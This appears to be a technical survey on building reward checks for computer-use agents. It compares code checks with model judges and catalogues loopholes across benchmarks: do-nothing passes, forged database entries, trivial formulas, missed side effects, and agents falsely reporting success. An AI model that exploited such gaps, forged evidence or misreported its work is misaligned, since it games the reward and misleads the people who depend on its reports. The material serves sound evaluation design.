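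Because the checks read the result, they can also grade agents that never use the screen. A judge that relied on screenshots would have little evidence for grading those agents. On 343 tasks suited to both methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% through the graphical interface and 67.2% through commands and scripts.

Wei and colleagues then compared the code with a model judge on 120 completed attempts that people had also graded. Both methods used the same checklist. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined their screenshots. It could get more screenshots if needed. The code matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 attempts, and the judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the code matched the human grade 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%, but one wrong item can change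 the verdict on a whole task.

In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent cells. It typed both words into one cell, but the sheet looked almost right in a screenshot. Code that reads the workbook detects the mistake. In a terminal, the decisive error message may have scrolled out of view before the screenshot is taken.

The checking code also made mistakes. In one task, the agent imported three pictures into the photo program darktable, then rated and tagged them as asked. The check still failed four of the ten items because it looked for the tags in a database file called library.db, while darktable now defines them in data.db. A model judge had passed all ten, and the disagreement revealed the fault.

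Wei and colleagues used judges in this way throughout development. The code and the judge disagreed on 159 of 450 practice tasks, and the code was wrong on 76 of those. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76. On the 120 tasks with human grades, the repairs raised the code's agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. Much of the code's lead over the judge therefore came from debugging that used a judge.

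The comparison also favours code because OpenComputer includes only tasks that code can check. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks that needed visual judgement. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for instance, code can find an arrow and two boxes in the file but may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly connects them.

### Reading the attempt with a judge

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, worked on web tasks and built a model judge called the Universal Verifier. It grades an attempt in several stages:

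1. A model writes a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, from the instruction alone. In early versions, one call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done.
2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the system keeps the most relevant few for each one. A judge that receives every screenshot at once can overlook details, while one that sees only the last few loses earlier evidence.
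3. The model scores the criteria from the agent's written actions, then again with the screenshots. A difference between the scores can expose a claim that the agent invented.
4. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
5. The system returns a process score for how well the agent worked and a pass or fail for the outcome. An agent that meets a login wall and reports it can get full marks for process, but it fails on outcome because the user still has nothing.

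Much of the improvement came from better rubrics. One task asked for a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early rubric also required ticket information and links to the event and songs, so it failed an agent that had done what the user asked. The newer rubrics leave out such requirements and avoid penalizing the same mistake twice. In another task, an agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two bands and report that person's net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

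To measure accuracy, Rosset and colleagues released CUAVerifierBench, which contains human grades for 246 attempts by a small web agent, Fara-7B. In-house experts graded 140 attempts, and outside annotators graded the other 106. The researchers compared their system with two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge reads up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge reads selected screenshots and the list of actions, but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up.

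| Judge and model | False positives, in-house set | False negatives, in-house set | False positives, outside set | False negatives, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

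In their original forms, the earlier judges passed at least 45% and 22% of failed attempts. Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design, but the choice of model also matters a great deal. Giving WebVoyager's judge the newer model cut its false positive rate from 45% to 10% on the in-house set, and the Universal Verifier passed 36% of failures when it ran on GPT-4o. The outside set gives a better estimate of the design's value because the developers tuned the system on the in-house set. On the outside set, with all three judges using GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier passed 8% of failures and the others passed more than a quarter.

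The Universal Verifier rejected almost a third of the successes. Its Youden's index on the outside set is 0.61, only a little above the 0.54 of WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2. The Universal Verifier still looks like the better choice for training, because more of its errors are false negatives, which an agent can't exploit for reward.

Rosset and colleagues also report that their verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. They measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the outside set, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.58, and two annotators' kappa with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57. But the annotators gave the grades used for the 0.58 figure after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. Against the grades they gave before seeing these, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, compared with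 0.57 between annotators, and the verifier missed 62% of the successes.

Of the 34 outcome grades that annotators changed after seeing the verdict, 31 went from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly right. One annotator had passed an agent that was looking for the cheapest used Porsche meeting certain conditions, then failed it after reading in the verdict that the agent's own search results included a cheaper one. The final grades may therefore be more accurate, but they are not independent of the verifier they are used to evaluate. The false positive rate is low with either set of grades, at 5% with the blind ones and 4% with the later ones.

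The number of model calls such a judge needs is another obstacle to using it in training. Judging a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls, though many can run in parallel. At that rate, judging the roughly two million attempts in a full CUA-Gym run would take about 130 million calls.

### Why the two papers favour different instruments

Wei and colleagues control the machines on which their tasks run, so they can open the files and databases. Rosset and colleagues grade work on public websites, whose owners, such as shops and airlines, won't let researchers query their databases. The web tasks also have less exact answers, since a restaurant may have no free tables or the user may accept a booking through a different site. Comparing the final state with a fixed expected value would grade such cases poorly.

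Commercial phone apps are just as closed. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 350 tasks in 94 of them. Each task has criteria for the steps the agent must complete, the quality of any text or image it produces, and the actions it must avoid, such as making a payment when the user asked only for a preview. The judge reviews the whole attempt and records relevant facts, because information needed for grading, such as a price, may appear on one screen and be gone by the last. It agreed with human graders 87.37% of the time.

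The judges in the two main papers also work differently. Wei and colleagues' judge starts from a few steps it picks from the written record, while the Universal Verifier rates every screenshot. Neither team tested its method on the other's tasks, so the 95 matches out of 120 don't show how the Universal Verifier would do on a spreadsheet. The verifier would probably still miss a value that never appeared on screen.

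### How judges go wrong

Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, tested judges on professional office tasks at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Their production judge scored three identical copies of one piece of work 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three the same score.

Even small differences like these matter in training. If the three copies formed a group of rollouts, their scores would have an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.074. GRPO would give the copies advantages of −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, so training would discourage the first copy and reinforce the third, although they are the same.

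Another judge gave a score of 0.5 to a reference answer for a financial memo, which should have earned full marks. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge still marked the chart items as correct, while noting that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". When Shi and colleagues added a vision model to read the charts, the reference answer scored 0.98. The new set-up also detected that a leading model had drawn a loss as a gain in one chart, and cut that memo's score to 0.35.

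The missing charts are the more serious problem for training, because an agent that gets credit for unseen charts could learn to insert them without getting the numbers right. Agents can also write text that manipulates a judge, but such text wouldn't affect a program that compares two numbers.

### Dividing a task between code and a judge

Shi and colleagues start from a rubric written by people who know the work. They turn every item that code can decide accurately into code, and leave the rest to a judge after a human expert has checked what the judge receives. Combined with the results from OpenComputer and the Universal Verifier, this suggests a rule for each task:

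1. List the separate facts that would make the request complete, and add none that the user didn't ask for.
2. If the application stores a fact and the builder can reach it, use code to read it there.
3. If an item depends on meaning or appearance, ask a judge about that item alone and supply all the evidence it needs. Missing evidence earns no credit.
4. Never let a judge's pass cancel a failure found by code. When the two disagree, have a person examine the attempt and repair whichever was wrong.

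Under the rule, code checks every item in the invented invoice task. The invoices table and the outbox hold every fact the user asked for, and the change log can reveal a status written directly into the database. A screenshot of the invoice could confirm the status and date but could not rule out a second receipt, and the agent's closing message that it had sent one would not prove it.

If the company had also asked for a short apology in the email with the receipt, the reward would use a judge as well as code. Code would find the email in the outbox and confirm the recipient, and the judge would read the full text to decide whether it apologised. Without that request, a judge could still help during development by reading a sample of complete attempts and flagging those where its verdict differed from the code's. It would probably flag an attempt that left the invoice "paid" and the outbox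 empty, which would lead the developer to the gap in the hurried check.

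## Writing the success condition

Once the builder has found the evidence, they must decide what it has to show. The success condition is the part of a check that tests whether the requested changes exist. Software engineers call this a postcondition. A condition can be too loose and pass work that doesn't meet the request, or too strict and fail work that does. One script can have both faults, and fixing one can introduce the other.

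### Matching words and numbers

WebArena is a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted copies of shopping sites, forums and other web applications. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which reuses WebArena's grading, describes three ways of comparing an agent's answer with the expected one. The exact_match rule requires identical text. The looser must_include rule passes any answer that contains the expected text, so an agent could pass by listing every plausible answer. The fuzzy_match rule uses a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing.

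A model that checks the agent's answer can also be too lenient. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, describes a WebArena task in which an agent had to say how long a route would take. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and WebArena passed it even though the correct answer was 63 minutes.

Shi and colleagues found similar gaps in checks on office documents. Some checks looked for certain words or numbers anywhere in a file, so an agent could pass by dumping them in a block of text instead of building the table the user wanted. Others gave credit for text the agent had copied from the instruction. One task scored the same figures in a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, so a single answer earned credit three times. Shi and colleagues now recompute the results from the agent's submitted work, merge repeated items, and use the reference file only as a secondary check.

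### Passing by doing nothing

In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and must follow the company's policy. The check compares the final database with the expected one, and in some tasks it also looks for required text in the agent's replies. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. If the task requires no text, an agent that never looks up the booking also passes.

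*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, reports that an agent returning immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent that printed all the data, and so also satisfied some of the text searches, passed 40% and 9.6%. Repeated trials don't expose the problem, because doing nothing gives the same result every time.

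Real agents often did worse than an agent that does nothing. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% of 50 airline tasks, but GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort completed 30% and DeepSeek R1 completed 10%, both below the do-nothing score. A working agent can fail a refusal task by making a change that the policy forbids. Doing nothing avoids that risk, so training on such a check would reward inaction.

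A successor, τ²-bench, appeared in 2025. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) screened the checks for 32 τ²-bench tasks against correct and incorrect results and did not have to exclude any. But the τ²-bench tasks it describes in detail involve banking and retail, so the screening doesn't show that anyone repaired the airline tasks.

Other checks also give credit for little or no work. Shi and colleagues found checks that scored a blank template or an unedited original file above 80%. An agent that declared every OSWorld task infeasible would pass the 30 that really are infeasible, about 8% of the benchmark.

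For most tasks, the starting state must score 0, so that an agent that does nothing fails. When the correct outcome is a refusal, the state shouldn't change, so the check needs other evidence, such as a reply that gives the customer the right reason. The builder can also pair the task with a nearly identical one in which the policy allows the change, so that doing nothing is correct in only one of them.

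### One wrong number in 38 documents

A check that gives the untouched file 0 and the reference answer full marks can still miss a serious error. Shi and colleagues used coding models to generate 603 programmatic checks for office work. All 603 gave the reference answers 1.0, but a program that returned 1.0 for every file would have done the same.

The researchers then took the deliverables from 38 tasks and corrupted the most important number in each. In real use, such an error would make the document worthless. None of the 38 checks failed the corrupted document:

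- In 25 tasks, the check missed the error completely and still gave 1.0.
- In the other 13, an individual item detected the error, but the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because the check averaged that item with many others.

The 25 checks that lacked a condition on the most important number need one added, while the 13 that had the condition need it weighted more heavily.

When an important item has a low weight, training can reinforce the worse document more strongly. Suppose a check averages 20 equally weighted items, one of which is the headline figure in a financial memo. A memo that gets only the headline figure wrong scores 0.95. Another memo has the right figure but lacks two formatting details, so it scores 0.90. If both come from the same group of rollouts, training reinforces the memo with the wrong figure more strongly.

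Shi and colleagues recommend hard gates for core facts. A hard gate is a pass-or-fail condition that overrides the average, so a wrong headline figure brings the whole score to 0. Item scores can then distinguish between documents that pass the gate. In the example, the two memos would score 0 and 0.90.

Scoring a whole task with a single pass-or-fail check causes other problems. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to find the right approval letter among several false ones in a set of emails and draw up a checklist covering ten files. The check makes one comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues report that a leading model got 0 while two weaker models got 1, which they call a ranking inversion. One task can't establish which model is better overall, but the score hides how much of the work each model completed. In another task, an agent that schedules a meeting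 at a slightly wrong time gets the same 0 as an agent that never tried.

A gate should cover only facts without which the result is useless, and it must accept every valid way of expressing them. A mistake in a gate makes a correct attempt lose all its points, rather than the few it would lose from a mistake in an ordinary item.

### Separating the answer from the check

CUA-Gym's developers tried to prevent loose conditions by changing who writes them. When one coding agent built the finished result and also wrote the reward function, Wang and colleagues found that the function tended to re-check the steps of the construction instead of the user's goal. They therefore divided the work:

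1. A coordinating agent starts two virtual machines for the task.
2. A second agent, the Generator, writes two scripts. One creates the starting state on the first machine, and the other creates the finished result, or golden state, on the second.
3. A third agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward function. It reads the task description and can query both machines, but it has no access to the Generator's scripts or working folder. Wang and colleagues call this separation an information barrier.
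4. A scanner searches the reward function for forbidden patterns.
5. The reward function runs on both machines. It must return exactly 1.0 for the golden state and 0.0 for the starting state.
6. If anything fails, the Discriminator writes a review and the Generator revises its scripts. After five unsuccessful rounds, the pipeline discards the task.

The scanner rejects six patterns:

- setting a flag such as chart_verified to true without computing it;
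- giving a flag a placeholder value and then awarding points for it;
- returning a fixed 0.5 or 1.0 without inspecting the machine;
- awarding points because a file exists, without examining its contents;
- launching external programs, whose output may vary and is easy to spoof;
- writing a comment such as "assume X is correct" in place of a test.

The Discriminator must also score only what the task changes. If a property already holds in the starting state, the reward function may use it as a precondition but may not award points for it.

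Separate authors can also expose mistakes in the golden state. One task required two spreadsheet scenarios named "Optimistic" and "Pessimistic", but the Generator's golden state had the pessimistic figures in both. The Discriminator's function scored it only 0.65, and the Generator corrected it in the next round. This resembles Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, in which two independently written programs test each other.

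Accepted tasks then go through two filters. First, models from several families vote on each task, and this vote removed about 3,100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts the rest, and both the reward function and a model judge grade its attempts. If the two grades differ too much, the task goes back to the Discriminator. This second stage removed another 1,278 tasks that were apparently impossible or trivial. Generating and verifying one task cost about 43 cents in model calls and machine time.

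Wang and colleagues take the fact that their training runs did not collapse as a sign that the rewards are sound. But they report no run on rewards written without the barrier, so the barrier's separate effect is unknown. They also acknowledge that loose conditions can survive the process, and some of their published examples are very loose.

One task asks the agent to copy 50 expenses in several currencies from a PDF into a spreadsheet, check the conversions, highlight the discrepancies, and add a summary and a pie chart. The reward function never compares an amount in the spreadsheet with the PDF. It counts any formula containing a multiplication sign as a conversion check, so =1*1 in every row would pass. It counts any text containing "abs" as a discrepancy formula. It requires six yellow rows but doesn't check which six. An agent could therefore get a reward of 1.0 for a spreadsheet with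 the expected headings, 50 rows of invented expenses and any pie chart, as long as the summary sheet listed the currencies beside SUMIFS formulas.

Another published checking function is both too strict and too loose. The task is to pad employee numbers with zeros using the spreadsheet function TEXT. If the agent writes =IFERROR(TEXT(A2,"00000"),"") and fills it down, every number comes out right, but the score is 0.30 because the check requires each formula to begin with TEXT. An agent that types A2, A3, A4, A5 and A6 into the cells as plain text also earns 0.30, because one component of the check only looks for those references in the text.

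Both functions give the golden state 1.0 and the starting state 0, as required. Those two results don't show how either function scores other states, including wrong spreadsheets and correct ones that differ from the reference.

### Fails that should have been passes

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, to find out how often checks reject correct work. Two language models labelled every attempt from its actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the attempts, including every one on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers.

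| Benchmark | Fails audited | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong fails (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% (9.8–29.4) |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% (9.7–41.9) |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% (4.5–32.1) |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% (0–13.8) |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% (9.7–41.9) |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% (10.4–22.0) |

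Dong and colleagues give an interval only for the pooled rate. The intervals for individual benchmarks apply the same formula, Wilson's, to their counts. They are too wide to rank the benchmarks, but the causes differ clearly. WebArena's text matching rejected good answers, including one agent's correct list of the five posts, among the top ten in a books forum, that recommended a single book. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where some ran into broken search engines or tests meant to block bots. The OSWorld attempts came from the repaired version, but its checks still rejected eight valid solutions. WorkArena's checks read particular records and fields in the application, and the audit found no wrong fails there.

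The overall rate of wrong fails depends on who labels the attempts. On the 104 attempts that all the labellers reviewed, it ranged from 7.7% based on one model's labels to 20.2% based on those of one group of people.

These percentages are also shares of failed attempts, whereas the false negative rate *b* used earlier is a share of real successes. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 OSWorld tasks, and all 60 of its passes are genuine. If the check wrongly rejected 14% of the 40 failures, it missed 5.6 of the agent's 65.6 real successes, so *b* is about 9%. The audit doesn't measure the false positive rate *a*, because Dong and colleagues did not examine any passes. It therefore doesn't show that strict conditions are more common than loose ones.

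Dong and colleagues recommend testing exactly what the task states. If the instruction doesn't specify a method, the check should accept any method that gives the requested result. If it does specify one, checking only the result is too loose. By this rule, the check for the spreadsheet task may require the TEXT function, but has no reason to require the formula to begin with it.

### Generated checks that reject everything

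Yin and colleagues tested whether language models can write checks that accept all valid solutions. For each of 222 tasks from six benchmarks, they gave each model the instruction and environment but no reference solution. They ran the models' checks on 4,993 hidden cases, which included correct solutions, harmless variations, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks.

All 19 models wrote checks that were better at rejecting wrong results than at accepting correct ones. Depending on the model, the checks rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong results and accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. On the main score, Youden's index as a percentage, GPT-6 Astra had the highest result in the standard set-up, 62.1. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 66.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

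The checks did worst on tasks that depended on the agent's interactions and the state of the environment, where they accepted an average of only 27.7% of correct results, compared with 79.2% on tasks that required the right function calls. A low rate of accepted attacks was therefore a poor sign of a check's quality. On the state tasks, checks by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the attacks but also rejected 77% of correct solutions.

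In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, checks that failed every case for their task accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. Such an all-reject check has a Youden's index of 0. In training, every rollout would receive a reward of 0, and the agent would learn nothing from the task.

Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty checks to requirements that the task did not contain. In one banking task, the model wrote a list of permitted tools and left out a harmless lookup of the customer's disputes. All nine correct solutions used that lookup, so the check rejected them. In a retail task, another check used keywords to find three office items in an order. Its keywords did not cover headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine correct solutions.

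The models had tested their own checks, but those tests did not reveal the faults. In eight of the 16 cases, the model tested only solutions that met its unnecessary condition. In the other eight, it submitted the check although no correct solution had passed it in testing. More reasoning didn't help much. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high changed its overall score by +0.5 points in one set-up and −1.3 in the other, and many of the high-effort runs used up their budget for executing tests.

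CUA-Gym's golden state protects against a reward function that rejects everything, since such a function can't give the golden state 1.0. It gives much less protection against a function that accepts only results resembling the golden state. To address this, Yin and colleagues suggest linking every condition to a sentence in the instruction or a rule of the environment, then testing a correct solution that differs from the golden state in some permitted way. They have not measured how well this works.

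### Expected values that go out of date

A single condition can be both too loose and too strict. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek models write checks for web tasks, then changed the starting data but kept the instruction the same. One task was to assign the item Plot B3 to a person named Rashida and leave its status unchanged. The status was "Active" when the model wrote the check, and one version of the check stored that word as the expected value. When the starting status was instead "Dormant", that check rejected agents that correctly left it alone and accepted a result in which the status had wrongly become "Active".

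In another task, two checks stored the identifier of a user named Elena. When the name later referred to a different user, both checks rejected every correct result.

Of the 172 generated checks that had graded every main test case correctly in the original state, nine made a mistake after the data changed. Such errors matter for training sets that reuse one instruction with different data. A developer can avoid them by having the check look up names and original values in the current starting state.

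### How WebArena's checks changed

WebArena Verified, a revised release from the software company ServiceNow, tries to correct both kinds of mistake. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) lists its main changes as audited tasks and reference answers, deterministic grading, and version control for the benchmark's data. *Web$hell* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 812 tasks and checks the agent's final response and recorded interactions.

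The new checks can still reject a correct result. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) explains that WebArena Verified replaced inspection of page contents with a search for particular network requests from the browser. The paper's own system, Baya, can create a requested forum post without sending the expected browser request, so the check fails even though the post exists. For a fair comparison, the researchers kept the corrected instructions but went back to checking the outcome.

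A network request is good evidence that an agent did more than open the right page. But requiring a particular request makes how the agent does the task part of the success condition. That may be acceptable when every agent uses the browser, but if an agent can also use an API, checking the forum's stored posts would be fairer.

For written answers, careful matching can reduce both false failures and false passes. *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark of web tasks, first removes differences in capitalisation, accents, spacing and leading or trailing punctuation. It then matches whole words, so an expected "10" doesn't match "100". For numerical answers, it converts forms such as "thirteen" and "57.7 million" to numbers and requires equality unless the task allows a tolerance.

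### Rewriting the invoice check

The hurried check for the invented invoice task passes any attempt that sets invoice 1042 to "paid". A developer who discovers this might save the database after one correct attempt and require every later attempt to match it:

```
reward = 1 if end.all_tables() == reference.all_tables() else 0
```

This check would reject everything except the saved copy. The change log records the time of each change, so a second attempt that did exactly the same work would produce a different log. A better check tests the three facts in the request and leaves the rest of the route open:

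```
customer = start.query("SELECT customer FROM invoices WHERE number = 1042")
invoice  = end.query("SELECT status, payment_date FROM invoices WHERE number = 1042")
receipts = end.query("SELECT recipient FROM outbox WHERE type = 'receipt' AND invoice = 1042")

paid    = invoice.status == "paid"
dated   = as_date(invoice.payment_date) == date(start.year, 3, 3)
receipt = len(receipts) == 1 and same_customer(receipts[0], customer)

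reward = 1 if paid and dated and receipt else 0
```

The check reads the customer from the starting state, so it still works if another version of the task assigns the invoice to a different customer. It parses the payment date before comparing it, so the storage format doesn't matter. Because the instruction gives no year, the developer sets the machine's clock to mid-March so that only one year makes sense. The check counts receipts because the user asked for one. It doesn't test the receipt's wording or the order of the steps, because the user specified neither.

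All three facts are hard gates, so an invoice with the wrong payment date fails even if the status and receipt are right. Partial credit could lead training to reinforce that failure. Suppose the developer awards 0.4 for the status, 0.3 for the date and 0.3 for the receipt. In a group of eight attempts, two are correct, one has only the date wrong, and five score zero. The average is 0.3375. CUA-Gym's method subtracts this average from each score, so the attempt with the wrong date gets an advantage of +0.36 and training reinforces it. With hard gates, that attempt scores zero and the average is 0.25, so its advantage is −0.25.

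Hard gates give no signal when none of the eight attempts succeeds. One compromise is to give incomplete attempts a fifth of their partial score. The attempt with the wrong date then earns 0.14. If the other seven earn 0, its advantage is +0.12, which reinforces it slightly. If two attempts in the group are fully correct, its advantage falls to −0.13. The compromise doesn't work with GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the reduction when only one attempt earns anything.

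With hard gates, the three checks give these verdicts:

| Attempt | Hurried check | Full database match | Rewritten check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Does everything correctly | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Sends the receipt first, then correctly updates the invoice | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Sets the status but leaves today's date and sends no receipt | Pass | Fail | Fail |
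| Does everything correctly but sends the receipt twice | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Completes invoice 1042 correctly but also marks 1041 and 1043 as paid | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Writes the status, date and receipt entry directly into the database | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The rewritten check still wrongly passes the last two attempts. In one, the agent made every requested change but also made two that nobody requested. In the other, the agent forged all the evidence, and the customer never gets a receipt.

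## Checking that nothing else changed

The rewritten invoice check tests every fact in the request, but it still gives full reward to an agent that also marks invoices 1041 and 1043 as paid, because it doesn't test those invoices. A complete check also needs a frame condition, which specifies what must not change.

### The frame problem

It is hard to write down everything that should stay the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969, while studying how a computer could reason about actions. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. Proving that the call will go through requires showing that the person still has a telephone after looking up the number, which doesn't follow from a description of what looking up a number does. If every action needed a separate statement for every fact it leaves unchanged, a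 program with 50 commands and 200 stored facts could need 10,000 statements. One solution is to list what each action changes and assume that everything else stays the same.

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter addressed the same problem in 1995 for specifications of computer procedures. A human reader of a specification assumes that the procedure should leave other records alone, but a state check tests only the conditions in its code. It can therefore reward an agent that makes the requested change but also damages other records.

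### An audit with edited solutions

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether two benchmarks detect unrequested changes. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps through programming interfaces. WorkArena's browser tasks run on ServiceNow's office software, and Dong and colleagues' audit found no wrong fails in its checks. Abrich, whose company develops automation software, borrowed the idea of mutation testing and edited the benchmarks' reference solutions by hand. Some edited solutions left out part of the work or changed a requested value. Others did all the work and added something nobody had asked for.

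Each test of an unrequested change followed the same steps:

1. Reset the application and run the edited solution through the benchmark's normal actions.
2. Inspect the resulting state with a separate program. In AppWorld, this program compares the number of rows written to each table with the number in a correct run. In WorkArena, it reads the saved record.
3. Run the benchmark's own check, unmodified.
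4. Count a pass as a false positive only if the separate program has confirmed the wrong result.

The separate inspection is necessary because some edits are harmless. For example, if an agent likes a song twice, the app may ignore the second request.

| Edit | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 runs, all rejected | 93 runs, 84 rejected and 9 harmless |
| Unrequested change | 48 runs: 9 rejected, 33 passed with no extra row written, 6 confirmed false positives | 36 runs, all confirmed false positives |
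| Correct solution to a nearly identical task | 43 runs, all rejected | 75 runs, all rejected |

In the nine harmless WorkArena runs, the agent left out a field whose default was already the requested value. Every confirmed false positive came from an unrequested change.

These counts don't show how common such gaps are. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checks' code, so the contrast between the first two rows partly reflects where Abrich looked. Variants of the same task nearly always got the same verdict, and the six AppWorld false positives come from only two task templates. The only unrequested change Abrich tried in AppWorld was repeating the last write.

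Abrich cites two other findings that checks can miss changes outside the task. Sun altered the final states of valid runs in three benchmarks, and the official checks rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all changes outside the task. A WorkArena user reported, from reading the source code, that the check for deleting a record would also accept the deletion of unrelated records.

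### The duplicate payment request

In one of the two AppWorld templates, the agent must request payment from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. The edited version repeats the last one, so one coworker gets two requests for the same meal and an extra notification. Both versions passed AppWorld's tests.

The tests check for some unwanted changes, namely which tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing requests. They then put the new requests into a dictionary, which holds one entry per key, with the receiver as the key. No test counts the requests, so a second request to the same coworker goes undetected. It overwrites the first in the dictionary, which leaves three entries that match the three expected shares.

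AppWorld builds three variants of this task, with different diners and amounts, and the duplicate passed in all three. The other three false positives came from a task to add songs to a music queue. Its tests compare sets of songs, which ignore repeats, so they still passed when the same song was added twice.

Repeating the write added rows in only five of the 16 templates that Abrich audited. The tests caught the duplicate in three of those five, including the templates for sending a text message and making a payment.

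### Why the order of filling fields mattered

For WorkArena, the edited runs filled in one extra field on a form, such as the category of an incident report, before submitting the form. Abrich scheduled 84 pairs, each with one edited run and one correct run. 48 pairs produced no usable result, either because WorkArena gave each copy of a task a new serial number or because the extra field was hidden or locked. In the remaining 36 pairs, both runs passed. The saved records of the edited runs contained the unrequested value along with all the requested ones.

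WorkArena has a safeguard against changes to fields outside the task. A script in the page sets a flag if one of those fields changes, and the check gives no reward if it finds the flag. But the flag exists only in that page, and submitting the form loads a new one, so a check that runs only after submission usually finds no flag.

BrowserGym, the framework that runs WorkArena, calls the check after every step, and a step can contain several actions. An agent that fills in a field and submits the form in one step gets the same single check as in the 36 pairs. Abrich therefore ran a further experiment in which filling in each field was a step of its own. The result depended on the kind of field and when the run filled it:

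| Extra field | When the run filled it | Runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | First | 12 | 0 in all |
| Drop-down list | Last | 4 | 0 in all |
| Text, or a link to another record | Last | 8 | 1 in all |

The likely cause is the timing of the browser's change reports. The browser reports a change to a drop-down list as soon as the user picks an option, but it reports a change to a text field only when the user moves to something else on the page. If the agent fills the text field first, moving to the next field sets the flag, and the next check finds it. If the agent fills the text field last, its next click is on the submit button, so the flag is set just before the new page erases it.

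Before submission, the flag was set in all four drop-down runs and in none of the eight others, which supports this explanation. But Abrich didn't record the flag being lost, and in two runs it was still set after submission, for unknown reasons. A repaired check that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

### What training learns from an ignored side effect

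The papers on three reinforcement learning methods, CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit, report training on 90 AppWorld tasks. A released set of the same size includes the three payment tasks. The methods' reward formulas use only the test verdicts, so a run that sends the duplicate earns the same maximum reward as the correct run. The reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages duplicates.

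Training is neutral toward a side effect only if the side effect doesn't change the chance of passing. An agent that ticks the box selecting every invoice on the page doesn't have to find invoice 1042. If this makes success within the step limit more likely, training will reinforce the shortcut, and the damage it causes will become more common. Abrich didn't train a model, so nobody yet knows whether training would amplify either of the two gaps in the audit.

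Agents sometimes repeat writes even when no one has planted the error. Among 249 baseline runs released with AppWorld in which an agent created a payment request, 29 sent the same request call twice. All 29 runs failed, so none of the repeats earned an undeserved pass. In nine of them, one of the failed tests required exactly one new request.

Agents commonly repeat a write because they don't know whether the first attempt worked. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied agents whose writes timed out or returned an error. When the agents could look up what had happened, leading models told to act exactly once duplicated 0.5% of the writes. When the first request was still on its way and a lookup showed nothing, they duplicated the effect in 56% of episodes. The agent reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so its closing message is a poor way to find duplicates.

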